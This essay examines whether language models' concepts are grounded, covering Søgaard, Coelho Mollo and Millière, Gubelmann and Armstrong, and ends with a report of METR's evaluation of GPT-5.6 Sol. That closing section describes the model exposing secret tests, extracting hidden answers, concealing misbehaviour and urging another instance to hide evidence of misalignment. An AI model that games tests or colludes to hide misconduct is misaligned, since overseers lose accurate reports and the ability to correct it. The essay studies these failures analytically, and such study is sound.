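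Newman's objection threatens this argument, because any structure fits any large enough collection if we can choose the relations freely. Søgaard replies that we can't choose them freely here, because the model has a fixed measure of distance and its relations are ones that people recognise. This rules out relations invented just to make a structure fit, but a symmetrical structure can still fit the world in several ways.

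Suppose four value words form a rectangle. "Kind" is 1 unit from "honest", and "cruel" is 1 unit from "deceitful". "Kind" is 2 units from "cruel", and "honest" is 2 units from "deceitful". Swapping "kind" with "cruel" and "honest" with "deceitful" preserves every distance, so a robot that matched its concepts to people's by distance alone could mistake vices for virtues. Real vocabularies are much less symmetrical, or the dictionaries wouldn't work. But opposites often occur in similar contexts ("that was kind of you", "that was cruel of you"), so it would be wise to check by some other means which end of the scale is good.

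### What training selects for

Some philosophers instead explain reference by a model's history. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke, the name "James" refers to James because somebody gave him that name and other people passed it on, even if they know little about him. Language models learn names from people who got them this way, so a model's "James" may refer to him too.

Søgaard worries that this is too permissive. Suppose two models complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because doors are things that people slam, and the other because it associates doors with Benny. They learned from the same text, so their histories give no reason to say that one understands the sentence better than the other.

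Coelho Mollo and Millière set a stricter condition, taken from philosophical theories of content. An internal state must carry information about something and must have acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning. They think the first part is easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can refer to it because they learned about it from others, and a model likewise gets information about things from people.

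The second part is harder, because predicting the next token seems to involve only language. Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer relies mainly on preference training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers purely for factual accuracy, and engineers train the model to favour the judges' choices. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model get facts right, which gives those states the function of tracking facts.

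They argue more tentatively that prediction can have the same effect in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from records of Othello games without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found directions in its internal activity that encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in this activity, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which shows that the network uses this information to make its predictions.

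Søgaard's best objection to this kind of view is that it treats identical models differently. Suppose a model already performs so well that preference training leaves all its weights unchanged. If preference training creates reference, the trained copy refers to the world and the original doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a very similar conclusion. They imagine an untrained model that happens to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, and say its states would have no content because nothing in its history makes some outputs correct and others mistaken. This is consistent, but it makes their kind of grounding a poor guide to behaviour, since the two models would do the same things.

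The argument also has a gap that matters for preference learning. Judges choose the answers they *believe* are accurate. Suppose they are right about 95 pairs out of 100 and share a misconception about the other five. A state that tracks the facts will match their choices on 95 pairs, while a state that tracks their beliefs will match on all 100. If the model can represent both, training will favour the state that tracks the judges' beliefs.

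Coelho Mollo and Millière think it misguided to worry much about exactly which content a state has, as long as the theory helps to explain behaviour. That may be reasonable in cognitive science, but an engineer has to know whether a model tracks harm or what raters think is harmful, because the two differ whenever an answer does damage that raters can't see.

### Does the grounding problem apply at all?

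Gubelmann argues that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to large language models. He traces the problem to theories that treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols in an inner language, which then have to explain how those symbols get their meaning. Words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them. "This is a dog" has a meaning because English speakers treat some uses of it as correct and others as mistakes. These norms leave patterns in text, and a model can learn the norms from those patterns. Since a neural network has no inner language of symbols, he sees nothing inside it that needs grounding.

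Coelho Mollo and Millière think the vectors themselves still have to "hook onto" the world. Gubelmann replies that this assumes that meaning is correspondence between words and things, a theory he rejects.

Gubelmann acknowledges that his argument depends on having no good reason to posit an inner language in language models. Fodor posited one in people because human thought is systematic, and Gubelmann held in 2024 that language models were not particularly good at systematic tasks such as drawing valid deductions. They have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that part of his case. Still, a network may be able to reason systematically without an inner language, so the improvement doesn't show that the models have one.

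Gubelmann also distinguishes philosophical problems from engineering ones by asking whether they would disappear if theorists changed how they think about them. By this standard, grounding in preference learning is an engineering problem, because a robot that maximises the brightness of a photograph will leave dirt on the floor regardless of what anyone thinks about meaning.

### Armstrong's forecast

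In 2020, Armstrong thought the symbols of GPT models were almost certainly ungrounded, so he predicted that these models would level off at or near the best human ability.

Armstrong compared two things a language model could learn in order to write like a person: a full physical model of people and their surroundings, or a much simpler model of how people write. GPT-3's success suggested that the simpler one was enough, since it hardly seemed plausible that GPT-3 was modelling human writers from electrons upwards. As long as the simpler model worked, training would not push the language model to replace it. A switch would happen only if the physical model did significantly better and the first steps towards it also improved performance. Armstrong thought the physical model might do better, but that the first steps towards it were very unlikely to help.

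He also tried to find out what GPT-3 understood. In one test, the text described a woman who went to work every day and said before each line that she had died on Friday the 5th. GPT-3 continued with her going to work on Saturday, with a probability of over 99.7 per cent. When the text mentioned her death only once, the probabilities were more evenly spread:

| Continuation for Saturday | Probability |
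|---|---|
| She went to work | 43% |
| She was found dead | 34% |
| She died | 11% |
| She did something suited to a weekend | about 11% |

Armstrong concluded that GPT-3 had some understanding of death, but not much, and that this understanding competed with a tendency to repeat the pattern. A reader proposed a useful control, moving her death to Sunday. If "she was found dead" remained just as likely for Saturday, GPT-3 would be reacting to the word "died" and not to what had happened to her.

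Another of Armstrong's tests was less convincing. He gave GPT-3 a list of contradictory instructions for continuing a text, and it ignored most of them. A reader objected that no continuation could have been clearly correct and that people often fail such tests too.

The reasoning behind the forecast has not held up well. GPT-3 often multiplied two-digit numbers incorrectly. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A few of the human contestants solved all six, so this result alone doesn't show that models have passed the ceiling Armstrong expected. But the problems were new, and a model of how people usually write would hardly have been enough to solve them.

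Armstrong's forecast assumed that models would go on succeeding by imitating how people write, and this is the premise that most clearly failed. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution whether or not anyone would have written it. Armstrong had listed reinforcement learning among the things that could put pressure on a model, so his reasoning allowed for this even though his forecast didn't. Both Olympiad models were trained this way, so their results don't show how far a model could have got by predicting text alone.

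The premise was doubtful even for pure prediction, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can write down the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves, after doing a single multiplication. A model has to factorise the product to predict the primes that follow it.

His claim that no gradual path led to a better model also looks weak. He treats a full physical simulation as the only alternative to imitation, but Othello-GPT learned something in between, a model of the board that improved its predictions without simulating physics. A language model could similarly learn a partial model of a kitchen or of somebody's beliefs, and each one could improve its predictions enough to be worth learning.

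None of this shows that the newer models' concepts are grounded. Mathematics is a poor test of grounding because it is largely about structure, so a system could do it well without connecting any symbol to a physical thing. The failed premises weaken Armstrong's inference that a system with ungrounded concepts is limited to human ability, whether or not the newer models' concepts are grounded.

Armstrong proposed a better test, training a model on physics papers up to 1904 to see whether it could produce relativity. He said he would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did. *GPT-1905* describes a model that comes close to his specification. It has 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers published before 1905, so its training text includes Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. A failure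 by such a small model would be weak evidence about larger ones. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text, but the text runs to the end of 1930, by which time relativity was well known.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training a model on images as well as text doesn't settle whether its concepts are grounded. They discuss CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. This connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, but the training rewards only correct matches, and it isn't clear that this gives any of the model's internal states the function of tracking dogs. Images can still help in practice. A robot with a camera has evidence about the floor in front of it that no text contains, even if it learned its concept of dirt from text.

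### Harm, honesty and the edges of a concept

A researcher can test whether a model shares people's concept of harm by comparing how the model and people arrange related ideas, looking for the concept in the model's internal activity, or changing that activity and seeing what happens. It helps to combine the last two methods. For example, finding a direction in Othello-GPT that encodes the board proves only that the information is there, so researchers also changed it and got different moves, which proved that the network uses it.

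Both steps are harder for values. The rules of Othello determine exactly what is on each square, so researchers could check what they had found. They have only people's judgments of how harmful an answer is, and these vary. Honesty is somewhat easier, because a researcher can ask about facts that the model demonstrably knows.

Fein and colleagues' tests provide some evidence of this kind. Some reward models dropped a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one. They seem to have had information about which answer was right, but something else outweighed it. Deleting a single direction from their internal activity didn't cleanly remove the bias. The models may not cleanly separate agreeing with the truth from agreeing with the user, or they may separate the two in a way that deleting a single direction can't isolate.

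High accuracy in ordinary cases isn't enough to show that a concept matches. Suppose a researcher believes she has found a model's concept of honesty, when it is really a concept of literal truth. She tests it on 1,000 statements:

| Kind of statement | Number | Literally true? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truths | 900 | yes | yes |
| Lies | 90 | no | no |
| True but misleading statements | 6 | yes | no |
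| Jokes and fiction | 4 | no | yes |

Applying the concept gives the correct answer for 990 of the 1,000 statements, or 99 per cent, and the wrong answer for the other ten. A cleaning robot with this concept could mop one tile and truthfully tell its owner that it had mopped in the kitchen.

The informative cases are therefore the ones where two candidate concepts give different answers. Armstrong suggested the same approach to test whether a model that continues a weather diary is following the weather or only the text. Suppose the diarist writes that if tomorrow is sunny, she will go away for two days and leave the diary behind. If the weather pattern points to sun, a model that follows the weather should predict a blank page. But Armstrong acknowledged that a model could also pass because it had seen similar jokes in other diaries. Tests of harm and honesty have the same weakness. People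 have written at length about white lies and misleading truths, so a model could handle these familiar puzzles without having learned the concept.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are fairly optimistic about value concepts, arguing that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty can give all three a connection to the world. To avoid harm, for example, a model has to be sensitive to what its answers might cause. They consider factual accuracy the clearest case, which makes sense because a judge can look up a date. But she usually can't find out whether somebody followed a piece of medical advice and became ill, so her preferences train the model on how harmful the advice looks.

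### Eleven hours or 270

Even a perfect concept of honesty wouldn't by itself make a model honest. A model needs the same concept to predict what an honest character in a novel will say and to write a convincing liar. Which concepts guide its own actions depends on what further training rewards and on how it interprets its task.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a model's measured success can differ from the success people intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to find the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

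METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as expected. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends almost entirely on how one counts such attempts:

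| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A simplified example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose that in ten attempts at long tasks, a model solves three honestly, fails three and cheats successfully in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if those four attempts are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so these tasks lie beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure and within it if cheating counts as success.

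METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The highest lies far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure, and leaving out the cheating removes all the data from several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

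The test results show that the model could pass the tests without solving the task, and that it often pursued passing instead. They don't show that it lacked a concept of solving the task, because an agent whose training rewarded passing would cheat even if it could distinguish the two. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may come from a misunderstanding about what was allowed.

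Other observations in METR's post suggest that misunderstanding isn't the whole explanation. METR noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. To conceal the right things, a model has to identify what its overseers would object to, which requires a value concept of a sort, and apparently a fairly accurate one. But it could be a concept of what gets a model into trouble rather than of what is wrong. The incidents also may not have involved the same tasks as the cheating, so they can't show what the model represented when it cheated.

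A more direct test would be to give the model records of its own attempts in a fresh session and ask which ones broke the rules. If it correctly identified 95 of 100 exploits as cheating, it would be hard to argue that it lacked the concept, and researchers could investigate why the concept had so little influence on its behavior. If it identified only half, clearer instructions might solve much of the problem.

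METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A better concept of what people object to would help a model either to behave well or to hide its misbehavior. METR tested capabilities more than alignment, and OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

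If a language model can tell whether an action is harmful, engineers can use its verdicts as the reward for a second model without defining harm by hand. This improves on a reward computed from pixels, because the judging model can read a description of the whole situation and apply a concept it learned from millions of people. But the second model is then trying to obtain favourable verdicts, so it benefits whenever the judge errs in its favour. GPT-5.6 Sol could benefit in the same way from errors in METR's tests. The judge is more likely to be right if it sees how the second model got its result as well as the result itself, since a stolen answer can look exactly like one the model worked out.
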